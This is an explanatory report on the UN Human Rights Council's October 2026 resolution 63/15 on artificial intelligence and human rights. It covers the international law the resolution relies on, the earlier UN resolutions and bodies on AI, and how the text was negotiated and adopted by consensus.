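# The UN Human Rights Council's first resolution on artificial intelligence and human rights (October 2026)

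## The Human Rights Council and the law it applies to AI

On 6 October 2026 the United Nations Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states that meets in Geneva, adopted resolution 63/15, "Implications of artificial intelligence for the promotion and protection of human rights", without a vote. The Council's resolutions on digital technology had dealt with AI since 2019, but this was its first detailed one on AI alone, as the international lawyer Yuval Shany notes in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*. According to La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), a dispatch from the Swiss news agency ATS, the resolution holds that AI must comply with international law at every stage from its creation to its use, that any application that fails to respect human rights must be banned, and that states should consider AI's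 effects on those rights when drafting laws and regulations. Two days later, Ahmet Kaya's *BM'den yapay zekâ uyarısı* (2026) repeated the first two points for Turkish readers. Both reports paraphrase the resolution, so they don't give its exact wording, which matters most for the ban.

Adoption without a vote means that no member asked for one, though some of the 47 members may still have disagreed with parts of the text. The Council normally passes texts this way. At the previous session, in the summer of 2026, it adopted 25 of 28 resolutions by consensus, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026).

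### The Council and its experts

The UN General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, created the Council in March 2006 to replace the Commission on Human Rights, which had lost much of its credibility. The vote was 170 to 4, with the United States opposed, according to *The Human Rights Council*, a handbook for newcomers from the Permanent Mission of Switzerland. The founding text, the UN General Assembly's *Human Rights Council* (2006), still governs membership. The Assembly elects the Council's 47 member states by secret ballot for three-year terms, and a candidate needs the votes of a majority of all UN members. African and Asian states have 13 seats each, which together give them a majority. Latin American and Caribbean states have eight seats, Western European and other states seven, and Eastern European states six. A state that has served two terms in a row cannot be re-elected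 immediately.

UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council to Hold its Sixty-Third Regular Session* (2026) lists China, India, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom as members for 2026, but not the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters. Non-members may attend as observers, speak and take part in negotiations, but they cannot vote. The United States could therefore comment on the draft of resolution 63/15 but could neither vote against it nor force a vote.

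The Council must hold at least three regular sessions a year. The 63rd ran from 7 September to 7 October 2026, and action on draft resolutions was scheduled for the last three days. Most of the earlier weeks went to presenting and debating reports, many of them by experts independent of governments, whom the UN calls special procedures. The Council appoints each expert or small working group to follow one theme or one country. These experts were writing about AI well before the Council devoted a resolution to it. In *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, David Kaye (2018) examined how AI affects the information people see. He wrote it as Special Rapporteur, the UN's title for a single expert of this kind. His successor, Irene Khan, presented a report on AI and free expression to the Council on 17 June 2026, and GICJ (2026), a Geneva NGO, recorded the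 debate that followed.

The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), headed by Volker Türk, serves as the Council's secretariat. Its staff support the experts and write the studies the Council requests.

### What a resolution can and cannot do

A Council resolution sets out the position of the members, or a majority of them, on an issue or country. A small core group of states drafts it and negotiates the wording with the others, according to ISHR Academy, a training site for human rights advocates. The preamble gives reasons and lists earlier documents, and the numbered operative paragraphs state what the Council affirms, requests or decides. Resolution 63/15 has a long preamble and 23 operative paragraphs.

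The Council has power over its own bodies and work. In October 2025 it set up a body to collect and preserve evidence on Afghanistan and extended 14 existing mandates for experts and investigators, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixtieth Regular Session after Adopting 35 Resolutions* (2025). It can also order studies and debates. For AI, it ordered a Council discussion in June 2027 and an OHCHR report due within a year, according to the ATS dispatch.

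The UN may lack the money to fulfil such requests. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Fifty-Ninth Regular Session* (2025) describes a July 2025 decision in which the Council voiced concern at a letter from High Commissioner Türk. He had written that his Office could not deliver certain activities in 2025 or 2026 because of the UN's financial crisis. A year later, Deputy High Commissioner Awa Dabo came to the organisational meeting before the 63rd session to brief states on these activities and on any others up to 2027 that the shortage might affect, according to the UN transcript. The report on AI is due within that period, so it may not arrive on time.

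The Council has much less power over states. The General Assembly authorised it to "make recommendations", and the Swiss handbook describes its resolutions as "not legally binding", though they carry strong political commitments. Under the UN Charter, only the Security Council can take decisions that every member state must carry out. A government does not break the law merely by ignoring resolution 63/15, and nobody can take it to court for doing so.

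The political commitment is still useful. Every UN member undergoes the universal periodic review, in which other governments question it about its human rights record and make recommendations, and a diplomat can cite a resolution to a state that let it pass. The Council also sets standards for others to adopt and occasionally drafts treaties, such as the protocol that lets children complain to a UN committee under the Convention on the Rights of the Child. That protocol binds only the states that have ratified it.

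### The two Covenants

Resolution 63/15 creates no legal duties of its own, so its legal force depends on the law it cites. Of the sources Shany lists from the preamble, the two most important are treaties. One is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the other is its counterpart, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Citing them is not unusual, and the Council's *Right to privacy in the digital age* (2023) also opens with them.

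The General Assembly adopted both Covenants in December 1966, and they took effect ten years later. The first protects rights including life, privacy, a fair trial, free expression, peaceful assembly, voting and equality before the law. The second covers work and fair working conditions, social security, health, education and a share in the benefits of science. AI affects rights under both, such as privacy when a camera scans faces and social security when a program decides who gets a disability payment.

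A Covenant binds only the states that have ratified it. Of the two leading AI powers, the United States has ratified only the Covenant on civil and political rights, and China only the Covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. Each has signed the other Covenant without ratifying it. A statement that AI must comply with international law therefore refers to partly different treaty duties for the two countries. Some human rights rules also bind all states as customary law, which arises from general practice that states accept as law, but these rules are narrower and harder to define precisely than a treaty text.

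The Covenants also differ in how much they require immediately. A state must respect and ensure civil and political rights from the day the treaty takes effect for it. It must take steps toward fully realising economic and social rights with the resources it has, although the ban on discrimination applies immediately. A poor country may therefore cite lack of funds to justify the slow spread of AI-assisted diagnosis in its clinics, but not to justify an unlawful surveillance system.

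Human rights lawyers sort what a state owes under these treaties into duties to respect, to protect and to fulfil:

- To respect a right, the state must not violate it through its own acts. A welfare ministry must not run a fraud-scoring program that cuts off people who are entitled to their benefits.
- To protect a right, the state must stop others from violating it. If private employers use recruitment software that screens out women, the government needs laws, inspectors and courts that can deal with them.
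- To fulfil a right, the state must take positive steps, for example by paying for an office where people can challenge an automated decision without hiring a lawyer.

The UN General Assembly's *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023) had already applied all three duties to the whole life cycle of digital technologies. The duty to protect is especially important for AI because private companies build most of the systems that governments, employers and hospitals use.

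### When a state may restrict a right

A few rights have no exceptions, such as the right not to be tortured and the right not to be punished merely for holding an opinion. But a state may restrict most of the rights that AI affects if it can justify the restriction.

To justify a measure, the state must show that it meets four requirements. It must be based on a law that is public and precise enough for people to foresee when the authorities may act (legality). It must serve an aim that the treaty accepts, such as public safety or the rights of others. It must be necessary and not just useful, so the state must choose a milder measure if one would achieve the aim. And the harm to the people affected must not outweigh the gain (proportionality). Lawyers disagree about whether the search for a milder measure belongs under necessity or proportionality, but a measure that fails this test is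 unlawful either way. *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report by Türk's predecessor as UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Michelle Bachelet, applies this framework to profiling, automated decisions and machine learning.

Suppose the police are looking for one man suspected of burglary, and they connect live facial recognition to the cameras around a square where 20,000 people are demonstrating. The software compares every face in the crowd with his photograph, which interferes with the privacy of everyone present and may deter people from joining the next demonstration.

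The police rely on a general statute that tells them to keep order. Nobody who read it could have foreseen mass face scanning, so the scan fails on legality. The aim, catching a burglar, is legitimate. But the police know where the man lives and could arrest him at home, so the scan is not necessary. It is also disproportionate, because if the software wrongly flags one face in a thousand, officers will have about 20 innocent people to stop for one arrest.

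In a second version of the case, the police have a credible warning that a known person will bring a bomb to the square, but do not know where that person is. A specific statute allows a scan with a judge's approval, and the system deletes every face that does not match within seconds. The same software, with the same error rate, might now pass. Whether it does depends far more on the use and its circumstances than on the product, which complicates any proposal to ban AI applications by type.

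The test fits some complaints about AI better than others. The second Covenant has its own clause for economic and social rights, which requires limits to be set by law, be compatible with the nature of the right and serve only the general welfare. In discrimination cases, the main question is whether a difference in treatment has reasonable and objective grounds. A benefits program that investigates immigrants more often than other claimants would need such grounds even if each individual check were lawful.

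### Companies and the UN Guiding Principles

Human rights treaties do not bind companies directly, because they are agreements between states. UN committees hear individual complaints under the Covenants only against states. Someone harmed by a private firm's AI system must normally rely on national law. If that law offers no protection, the victim's claim under the treaty is against the state, for failing in its duty to protect.

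The Council tried to narrow this gap in 2011, when it endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the work of the political scientist John Ruggie. The Guiding Principles restate the duty of states to protect people from abuse by companies. Under them, companies of any size have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, and both states and companies should give victims access to a remedy. The main tool for companies is human rights due diligence, a continuing process in which a company identifies how its activities may harm people's rights, acts to prevent that harm, checks whether its actions worked and reports on the results. A company that has caused or contributed to harm should help to put it right.

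The responsibility extends beyond a company's own actions. In the example of the demonstration, the firm that sold the facial recognition software stopped nobody in the square, but the harm came through its product. Under the Guiding Principles, the firm should have looked into how the software was likely to be used before selling it. It should also use any influence it has over the police, such as through contract conditions or control of software updates. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship.

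All of this is a standard of conduct with no legal force unless a national legislature writes it into law. Its application to AI is also fairly recent. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) sets out how the Guiding Principles apply to governments and businesses that buy or use AI systems. A public authority that runs a purchased system acts for the state, so the police force in the example must respect the rights to privacy and assembly whether its own engineers or an outside supplier wrote the software.

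## Earlier UN resolutions and bodies on AI, and in what sense this one was first

Journalists and officials had called several UN texts on AI a first before resolution 63/15. *UN rights council calls for AI transparency* (2023), a report by the news agency AFP, described a July 2023 resolution as the Human Rights Council's "first look" at the development of AI. In March 2024, UN News also used the word "first" for a General Assembly resolution. Shany makes a narrower claim, that resolution 63/15 is the Council's first detailed text on AI alone. Whether that is true depends on what the earlier texts covered.

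### The Council's series on digital technologies

Much of the Council's earlier work on AI came through a series of resolutions titled "New and emerging digital technologies and human rights". South Korea led the series from the start and brought a new text every two years from 2019, according to *UN Human Rights Council Adopts ROK-led Resolution* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco and Singapore were the other members of the core group in 2023 and 2025.

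The first text, the UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (resolution 41/11, 2019), does not mention AI. It mainly ordered research. The Council asked its Advisory Committee, 18 independent experts who serve as its think tank, to report by 2021 on the opportunities and risks of new digital technologies, and it scheduled a panel discussion for the summer of 2020. The Committee got no extra money for the work. The Council adopted the resolution without a vote.

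Resolution 47/23, the UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2021), did not name AI either, though its preamble stressed human oversight of new technologies. It asked OHCHR to hold and report on two expert consultations, one on technical standards and the other on how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies. Technical standards are specifications that engineers agree on so that products from different makers work together or reach the same level of safety. The resolution was the only one of the four texts that went to a vote, and it passed 44 to 0, with China, Eritrea and Venezuela abstaining.

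In those years, the Council addressed AI in a separate series of resolutions on privacy. In its privacy resolution of September 2019, it ordered the study of AI that became Bachelet's 2021 report. The Council's work on AI can therefore be dated to 2019, even though the South Korean-led text of that year leaves out AI.

AI entered the South Korean series in July 2023, less than eight months after the release of ChatGPT. Resolution 53/29, the UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023), still covers digital technology in general, but two long paragraphs of its preamble and one of its nine operative paragraphs deal with AI. The operative paragraph highlights the need to respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. It names six matters for particular attention:

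- protection from harm, through safe systems, human rights impact assessments, due diligence, human oversight, legal responsibility and effective remedies
- protection from discrimination, including through accurate and representative training data and audits for bias
- transparent systems, and adequate explanations of decisions that AI supports
- data practices that comply with human rights law, from collection to deletion
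- stronger powers and staff for the public authorities that oversee AI
- research and shared experience on preventing the spread of disinformation and hate speech

The wording commits states to little. The Council refers to "the need to pay particular attention" to these matters but does not call on governments to pass a law or stop a practice. Still, a 2023 Council text already included the point that human rights apply at every stage of an AI system's life, one of the three points that made the news in 2026.

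Global Partners Digital, a civil society group that had sent comments to the negotiators, called the life-cycle wording a "key win" in *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023). It regretted that states had left out a recommendation to ban AI systems that are incompatible with human rights law, and that they had not said explicitly that safeguards must be in place before a system is released.

### Who stood aside in 2023

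Resolution 53/29 passed without a vote, but China and India disassociated themselves from the consensus, declaring that they did not share it without blocking the text. According to AFP, states sometimes do this when they have reservations but don't want to cause trouble. China's representative complained of "controversial content". AFP gives no reason for India's decision.

India had changed its position. *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2019), the UN Human Rights Council's record of the draft of resolution 41/11, lists India among the sponsors, and India voted for the 2021 text. China had already abstained in 2021.

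Two years later, China joined the consensus on the next text in the series, but with objections. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 31st meeting* (2025), its delegate said that the text did not clearly reflect the Council's rules on the participation of non-governmental organisations in a planned meeting, and that it should not include language that lacked consensus among states. He also called the subject important.

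### A draft that disappeared

On 14 February 2024, the Council's president appointed three ambassadors, Marc Bichler of Luxembourg, Yun Seong-deok of South Korea and Muhammadou Kah of The Gambia, to lead discussions on AI and the digital divide, the gap between people with and without access to digital technology. Their task included asking what more the Council needed to do, according to *Co-facilitation, New Tech.& A.I. and the Digital Divide*, from Luxembourg's Permanent Mission in Geneva.

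In their first answer, an informal paper of April 2024, the UN Human Rights Council co-facilitators (2024) acknowledged that the Council had begun to act on AI with resolution 53/29 and said that it should "deliver more". The options included authoritative guidance on how existing rights apply, proposals to the General Assembly for developing international law, and a new independent expert on AI and data.

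By July the UN Human Rights Council's co-facilitators had drafted eight recommendations, which appear in *New Technologies, Data, Artificial Intelligence (A.I.), and the Digital Divide* (2024). They proposed a resolution to set up a task force, with members from every region and from inside and outside government, to coordinate the Council's scattered work and follow the development of AI. They also wanted states to report on AI in the universal periodic review. They were more cautious about the new expert, suggesting only that the Council "explore the opportunity" of appointing one.

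The Gambia and Luxembourg then consulted other governments on a draft resolution. The UN Human Rights Council's calendar entry, *Informal consultations on the draft resolution on strengthening the HRC's work* (2024), gives the date as 27 September and the subject as the Council's work on digital technologies, the digital divide, data and AI. The entry does not list South Korea, the third country in the discussions, as an organiser.

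The Council ended the session two weeks later without adopting the draft. The Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 57th session of the Human Rights Council* does not include it among the 38 adopted texts. The group also counts no rejected texts, so the draft did not fail in a vote. Presumably its sponsors withdrew or postponed it. If it had passed, it would have been a Council resolution with AI in its title two years before 63/15, though not one on AI alone.

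### The 2025 resolution

Better coordination was also the main aim of resolution 59/11 of July 2025. Resolution 53/29 had asked OHCHR to map what the Council, its experts and the UN's treaty committees had said about digital technology and to identify the gaps. WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), prepared for a student simulation of the UN, reprints the resulting 2024 report. According to the Council's summary record, Yun said when introducing the 2025 draft that the remaining problems included poor coordination, overlaps, contradictions and weak implementation.

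In response, the resolution ordered regular meetings between UN human rights bodies and other UN agencies that work on digital technology. It also ordered OHCHR to write a study clarifying what states must do, and what companies are responsible for, across the life cycle of digital technologies. Governments, companies, academics and civil society were to meet and share experience. The estimated cost was $107,200. The UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025) shows that the draft had 40 sponsors on 1 July. Another 21 joined before the Council adopted it without a vote.

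Resolution 63/15 therefore requested an AI report when a study covering some of the same ground had already been requested. If South Korea keeps to its two-year schedule, its next text will come up in the summer of 2027, around the time of the Council's June discussion on AI.

By then the Council was also addressing AI in its other work. On 6 July 2026 the Council adopted by consensus a resolution on disinformation that includes passages on generative AI, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression*. A Swiss government statement in Ziegler's *The impact of AI on human rights* (2026) describes AI as a focus of the whole 63rd session.

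### UNESCO and the General Assembly

Outside the Council, UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, acted first when its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence by acclamation in November 2021. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first widely adopted global standard on AI ethics. UNESCO added two tools to help governments apply the Recommendation. One assesses how ready a country is to develop AI responsibly and where its institutions fall short, and the other examines the ethical impact of a particular system.

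The Recommendation is not binding, but UNESCO's constitution requires member states to report on what they have done about it. The Council's 2023 resolution and General Assembly resolution 78/213 of the same year both cite the Recommendation.

Resolution 78/213 covers human rights and digital technology in general, from internet shutdowns to encryption. Its preamble warns that AI without safeguards may reinforce racial and gender discrimination. On some points the UN General Assembly used firmer language than the Council had in July. It called on states to consider laws with effective sanctions, and with remedies for people whose rights are harmed in the digital world. It also called on companies to build respect for human rights into new technologies from conception onward. In 2025 Czechia's delegate welcomed that the Council's resolution repeated wording from 78/213 against AI applications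 that cannot comply with human rights law.

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI alone, resolution 78/265, without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 other countries backed it. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, a UN News report republished by Global Issues, described it as the Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI. The resolution mainly concerns how "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI can serve sustainable development, but it also affirms that people's rights need protection throughout the life cycle of AI systems.

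China followed in July 2024 with a resolution on capacity-building, the UN's term for helping poorer countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions. More than 140 countries sponsored it, the United States supported it, and it also passed without a vote. The American resolution was mainly about how countries should govern AI, while the Chinese one was mainly about who has access to it. The Assembly addressed military uses in separate resolutions on autonomous weapons and on AI in international security, which Hickok and colleagues also describe.

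### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on digital technology. In it they promised two new UN institutions for AI: a scientific panel and a regular meeting on governance. An advisory body of experts appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended both.

The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance with resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and summarise it in an annual report, but they don't carry out their own experiments or tell governments which policies to choose. The Global Dialogue brings governments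 together with companies, researchers and civil society to discuss policy, but it cannot make rules. Both deal only with non-military AI.

Member states agreed on the panel's design but not on its members. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States had led the Assembly's AI resolution two years earlier, under a different president, but now argued that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role.

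The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel released its Preliminary Report there. According to Hickok and colleagues, the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions, and it stressed an urgent need for guardrails. Guterres announced at the meeting a pledge on child safety, a network and a fund to help countries build AI capacity, and an initiative on the environmental effects of AI.

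Hickok and colleagues have a stake in the subject, since they write for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group that proposed an international panel of this kind to the advisory body in 2023. They see growing international agreement on AI governance based on human rights, which is hard to reconcile with the American vote in February.

The Human Rights Council therefore had a new source of scientific evidence when it met in September. The panel can report that a type of system often misidentifies people or that children are being harmed, but it does not decide whether a state has violated a right. The Council, which has no scientific staff to test a system, can state how human rights law applies.

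### After October 2026

Within weeks, in November, the General Assembly's Third Committee, which handles human rights, approved a Norwegian-led resolution on human rights defenders and new technology by 167 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions. ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026), a report by a Geneva organisation that supports such defenders, says that the text strengthens protection against unlawful surveillance, violence that technology makes easier and repression across borders, and calls for more accountability from states and technology companies. The full Assembly normally makes the final decision on the Committee's texts in December. Another committee text in November concerned support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

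Norway had led a resolution on the same subject in the Human Rights Council, which adopted it by consensus in April 2025 with more than 50 sponsors, according to the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. Four countries opposed the later text in the General Assembly, where all 193 UN members can vote. Consensus among the Council's 47 members, including on resolution 63/15, therefore does not guarantee agreement across the UN.

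### In what sense it was first

The main texts, in order of date, were:

| Date | Body | Subject | How adopted | What it created or ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Council | Digital technologies (41/11) | Without a vote | Expert report, panel discussion |
| July 2021 | Council | Digital technologies (47/23) | 44–0, 3 abstentions | Two consultations with reports |
| Nov. 2021 | UNESCO | AI ethics | By acclamation | Global ethics standard |
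| July 2023 | Council | Digital technologies, including AI (53/29) | Without a vote; China and India disassociated | Map of UN work, report on companies |
| Dec. 2023 | Assembly | Digital technologies and human rights (78/213) | Without a vote | Recommendations to states and companies |
| March 2024 | Assembly | AI and sustainable development (78/265) | Without a vote | Recommendations on governing AI |
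| July 2024 | Assembly | AI capacity-building | Without a vote | Recommendations on helping poorer countries |
| Sept. 2024 | Assembly | Global Digital Compact | Without a vote | Promise of an AI panel and dialogue |
| July 2025 | Council | Digital technologies, including AI (59/11) | Without a vote | Regular UN meetings, study of legal duties |
| Aug. 2025 | Assembly | AI panel and dialogue (79/325) | Without a vote | Scientific Panel, Global Dialogue |
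| Oct. 2026 | Council | AI and human rights (63/15) | Without a vote | Discussion in June 2027, OHCHR report |
| Nov. 2026 | Assembly's Third Committee | Human rights defenders and new technology | 167–4, 8 abstentions | Text for the full Assembly |

Shany's claim holds. Resolution 63/15 deals only with AI, which no earlier Council text in the table does. Resolution 53/29 came closest on substance, but it gave AI only one full operative paragraph and mentioned it in three others as one technology among several.

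The Council had already considered AI before this resolution, as AFP's use of the same phrase in 2023 shows. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs can reasonably say that its series was the first in the Council to cover the overall human rights effects of new technologies, including AI. The General Assembly had adopted a resolution on AI alone two and a half years earlier, so this was not the UN's first. The Council of Europe had also opened a detailed, binding treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024.

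The resolution's lack of novelty may help diplomats who want to use it. Governments that let the life-cycle principle pass in earlier texts will find it hard to dismiss it as new. China and India can reply that they did not support the Council's version in 2023, but the General Assembly affirmed the same principle without a vote in March 2024.

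## How the resolution was negotiated and adopted

Bangladesh announced the draft of resolution 63/15 on 24 August 2026, and the Council adopted it 43 days later. The 2024 attempt took about eight months and produced no resolution.

### The announcement in August

Two weeks before the 63rd session opened, the Council met to settle its timetable, and governments announced the drafts they were preparing. According to the UN transcript, Bangladesh's delegate spoke for a core group that included Egypt and Nepal, but did not name the other members. The draft resolution already had its final title.

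The delegate began with the benefits of AI for education, health care, research and public services before raising human rights concerns, above all where AI influences decisions about individuals. Bangladesh promised a "balanced" text that the Council could adopt by consensus. The text would build on earlier work without duplicating it or creating "parallel mechanisms", and international cooperation and help for countries with less capacity would be integral to it. Egypt's delegate added that the development and use of AI should remain consistent with existing human rights law.

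Other governments could tell from these phrases roughly how far the sponsors meant to go. A balanced text covers the benefits of technology as fully as the harms, which reassures states that fear new restrictions. A parallel mechanism would be a new expert, committee or working group in addition to the Council's existing ones. The co-facilitators of 2024 had proposed a task force and raised the possibility of a new expert, but Bangladesh gave up both options before negotiations started. Egypt's reference to existing law suggested that the group would not seek new rights or duties either.

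South Korea spoke later in the meeting for the group behind the older series of resolutions on digital technologies. During the session, the group planned to make a joint statement on the growing effects of new technologies, including AI, on human rights, which would also stress coherence across the Council's work and the effective use of existing processes and resources. The delegate invited states to the meeting with companies and civil society that resolution 59/11 had ordered, which was due between the 63rd and 64th sessions. South Korea and its partners had also postponed their next resolution on local government until September 2027, and the delegate hoped that others would make similar savings.

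South Korea, which had led the Council's digital resolutions since 2019, responded to another group's announcement of an AI resolution with an appeal for coherence. Although it did not mention the Bangladeshi draft, a diplomat could reasonably take the appeal as a warning against starting a second series. But the appeal may have been routine, since the European Union, Australia and several others used the same meeting to call for fewer or cheaper resolutions. The two camps also overlapped, as Egypt, a leader of the AI draft, was one of South Korea's partners on local government.

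Other drafts touched on the same subject. Australia and Timor-Leste were preparing a text on the role of national human rights institutions (independent public bodies that monitor rights within a country) in the digital space, including on AI. Armenia had a draft on women, girls and digital technologies, and Argentina had one on cyber harassment. When the session opened on 7 September, Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) described countries as bringing "competing proposals" for governing AI to the Council. High Commissioner Türk called that day for governments to agree on limits, a more definite goal than Bangladesh had announced.

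### Consultations and the deadline

In early September, the Council's calendar listed four informal consultations on the AI draft between 16 and 18 September. The organisers were Algeria, Austria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Kuwait and Nepal, which presumably made up all or most of the core group. Writing for the International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of judges and lawyers, Velez (2026) describes the text in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* as the work of Bangladesh and other states from the Global South. All the organisers except Austria fit that description. Austria had also belonged to South Korea's core group in 2023 and 2025, so at least one government had inside knowledge of both sets of negotiations.

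At an informal consultation, the sponsors present their draft and other delegations propose changes. The sponsors decide which to accept, because the draft remains theirs until the Council acts on it. A delegation that fails to persuade them can later propose an amendment or, if its country is a Council member, ask for a vote.

The Council's rules require at least one open consultation on every draft. This one had four, all within three days in a crowded part of the session. Roughly 35 resolutions were under negotiation, according to *Standing Up for Human Rights at the 63rd Human Rights Council*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Switzerland and Morocco planned to start negotiating two texts on transitional justice on 15 September, and the Marshall Islands planned a consultation on the legacy of nuclear testing on 16 September. An embassy with only two or three diplomats to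 cover all of this had to choose which negotiations to attend.

In August, the Council's president had asked sponsors to schedule consultations with smaller delegations in mind. Rwanda's representative said that consultations should not be a "mere procedural formality" and should give states a real chance to raise concerns and find common ground. The risk for the AI draft was that large, well-staffed missions would have more influence on the wording than the developing countries on whose behalf the sponsors asked for a greater role in AI.

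Sponsors had to submit their drafts by 1 p.m. on 24 September, six days after the last scheduled consultation. The Council could extend the deadline only in exceptional circumstances and by no more than 24 hours. Poland, Australia, Chile, South Korea and South Africa planned an event for 23 September on a study by the Council's Advisory Committee of how AI systems affect good governance. The event came too late to shape the text much before submission.

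The resolution was adopted twelve days after the deadline. In that period, a draft's sponsors can keep negotiating and announce changes when they introduce it, and other states can submit written amendments.

### Adoption on 6 October

The Council adopted the AI resolution on the second-to-last day of the session, one of 37 resolutions by Velez's count. The next day, Swissinfo's *UN Human Rights Council in Geneva calls for safeguards on AI* (2026) presented it as a warning about the threats from AI systems. Bangladesh had put AI's benefits first in August. According to Shany's article for the Institute for Ethics in AI, the preamble lists both gains in areas such as health and education and a long series of risks.

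Shany counts 13 co-sponsors from four of the five UN regional groups. Co-sponsors put their names to a draft, which is more active support than letting it pass. The six organisers come from only the African, Asian and Western European groups, so if all six signed, the other seven co-sponsors included at least one state from Latin America and the Caribbean or from Eastern Europe.

The digital technologies resolution of 2025 had more than four times as many sponsors as the thirteen Shany counted for the AI text. At the 63rd session, China put forward a resolution on accessibility on behalf of 47 countries, according to *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The final list for the AI text may be longer than Shany's count if states added their names afterwards. A short list also doesn't indicate opposition,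 because the initiative was only six weeks old, whereas South Korea had had six years to gather partners for the digital technologies resolution. But it does mean that the consensus on 6 October depended much more on governments that did not object than on governments that had publicly backed the text.

No record of the adoption meeting has been found, so it is unknown who introduced the resolution, whether the core group revised it orally, whether any state proposed amendments, and which states explained their position or disassociated themselves. Nor is it known whether the United States, China, India and the European Union spoke, or what they said. These details usually come from the summary record that the UN Human Rights Council publishes for such meetings. The summary record for 7 July 2025, when the Council adopted resolution 59/11, came out five weeks later and contains China's objections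 to that text.

China and India were Council members and could each have forced a vote, but neither did. On 5 October, the day before, the Council had adopted China's accessibility resolution by consensus. According to China's ambassador, Jia Guide, that resolution deals with the opportunities and challenges of AI and calls on countries to prioritise innovation, openness, fairness and safety in new digital technologies. So China was willing to have the Council address AI, at least in a text it had drafted itself. Neither that resolution nor India's decision to stand aside in 2023 shows how either government saw the Bangladeshi text.

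The United States' position is harder to determine. In July 2023 its ambassador, Michele Taylor, called the Council's resolution on digital technologies and AI a step forward, AFP reported. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. It was no longer a member of the Council in October, so the lack of a vote is no evidence of its view. The European Union's delegate announced three EU resolutions in August, on Afghanistan, Burundi and Russia, and did not mention AI. Austria, an EU member, helped run the consultations on the draft, but that does not commit the other 26 governments.

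### What consensus shows

The August meeting shows, on a small scale, how the Council decides without voting. The president proposed tighter speaking limits for the session and asked whether any member wished to comment. Nobody did. The president asked whether agreement could be assumed, and then announced, "It is so decided." A resolution passes without a vote in much the same way, after the sponsors have introduced it and other states have had a chance to speak, and no government has to state its agreement.

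Adoption without a vote shows that none of the 47 members thought its objections worth a vote. This is informative because members do ask for votes. At the same session, the resolutions renewing investigations or monitoring of Russia, Sudan and Venezuela were all put to a vote, according to Velez. But those texts put particular governments under scrutiny, which gave those governments' allies a reason to resist. The AI resolution does not name an offender or send investigators, so a sceptical government lost little by letting it through.

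A government may stay silent when a resolution is adopted without a vote because it supports every paragraph, has no view, dislikes the text but expects to lose, or intends to ignore the result. A vote distinguishes at least some of these positions. The 2021 vote on the digital technologies resolution recorded abstentions by three states, including China. Had nobody requested that vote, the resolution would have been recorded as adopted without a vote, like the one of October 2026, and the three states' doubts would have been visible only if they had voiced them.

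Governments can state reservations from the floor. In an explanation of position, a delegate may say how the government understands a disputed phrase, or that it does not regard a paragraph as a precedent. A disassociation goes further and rejects a paragraph or the whole consensus, as China and India did in 2023. Neither changes the resolution's text or how the UN lists its adoption. Both appear in the meeting record, which far fewer people read than the resolution.

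A government that disassociated itself from a paragraph of resolution 63/15 can later answer that it never agreed to that paragraph, for example when a diplomat cites it over the government's use of AI to monitor its critics. The resolution alone doesn't show which states can say this, and the record of the meeting is not yet available.

States can also express disagreement by proposing amendments. At the Council's previous session, in the summer of 2026, they submitted 20 written amendments. The Council rejected nine by vote and their sponsors withdrew the other 11, according to the Universal Rights Group. The Council can vote on several amendments to single phrases and still adopt the whole resolution without a vote, so a resolution adopted this way may still have been openly contested.

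Seeking consensus also affects what a text says. Any member can ask for a vote, and sponsors who have announced consensus as their goal, as Bangladesh did, want to avoid one even if they would win easily, because many abstentions would make the resolution look like the position of one camp. Each reluctant government can therefore ask for weaker wording in return for not requesting a vote.

Civil society groups wanted the Council's 2023 resolution to recommend a ban on unlawful AI systems. States instead acknowledged that "certain applications" of AI present an unacceptable risk to human rights, and gave behavioural prediction and the scoring of individuals as examples. They did not call for any action to address that risk. Global Partners Digital (2023) called this a weakened compromise. China and India disassociated themselves from the resolution despite the concession.

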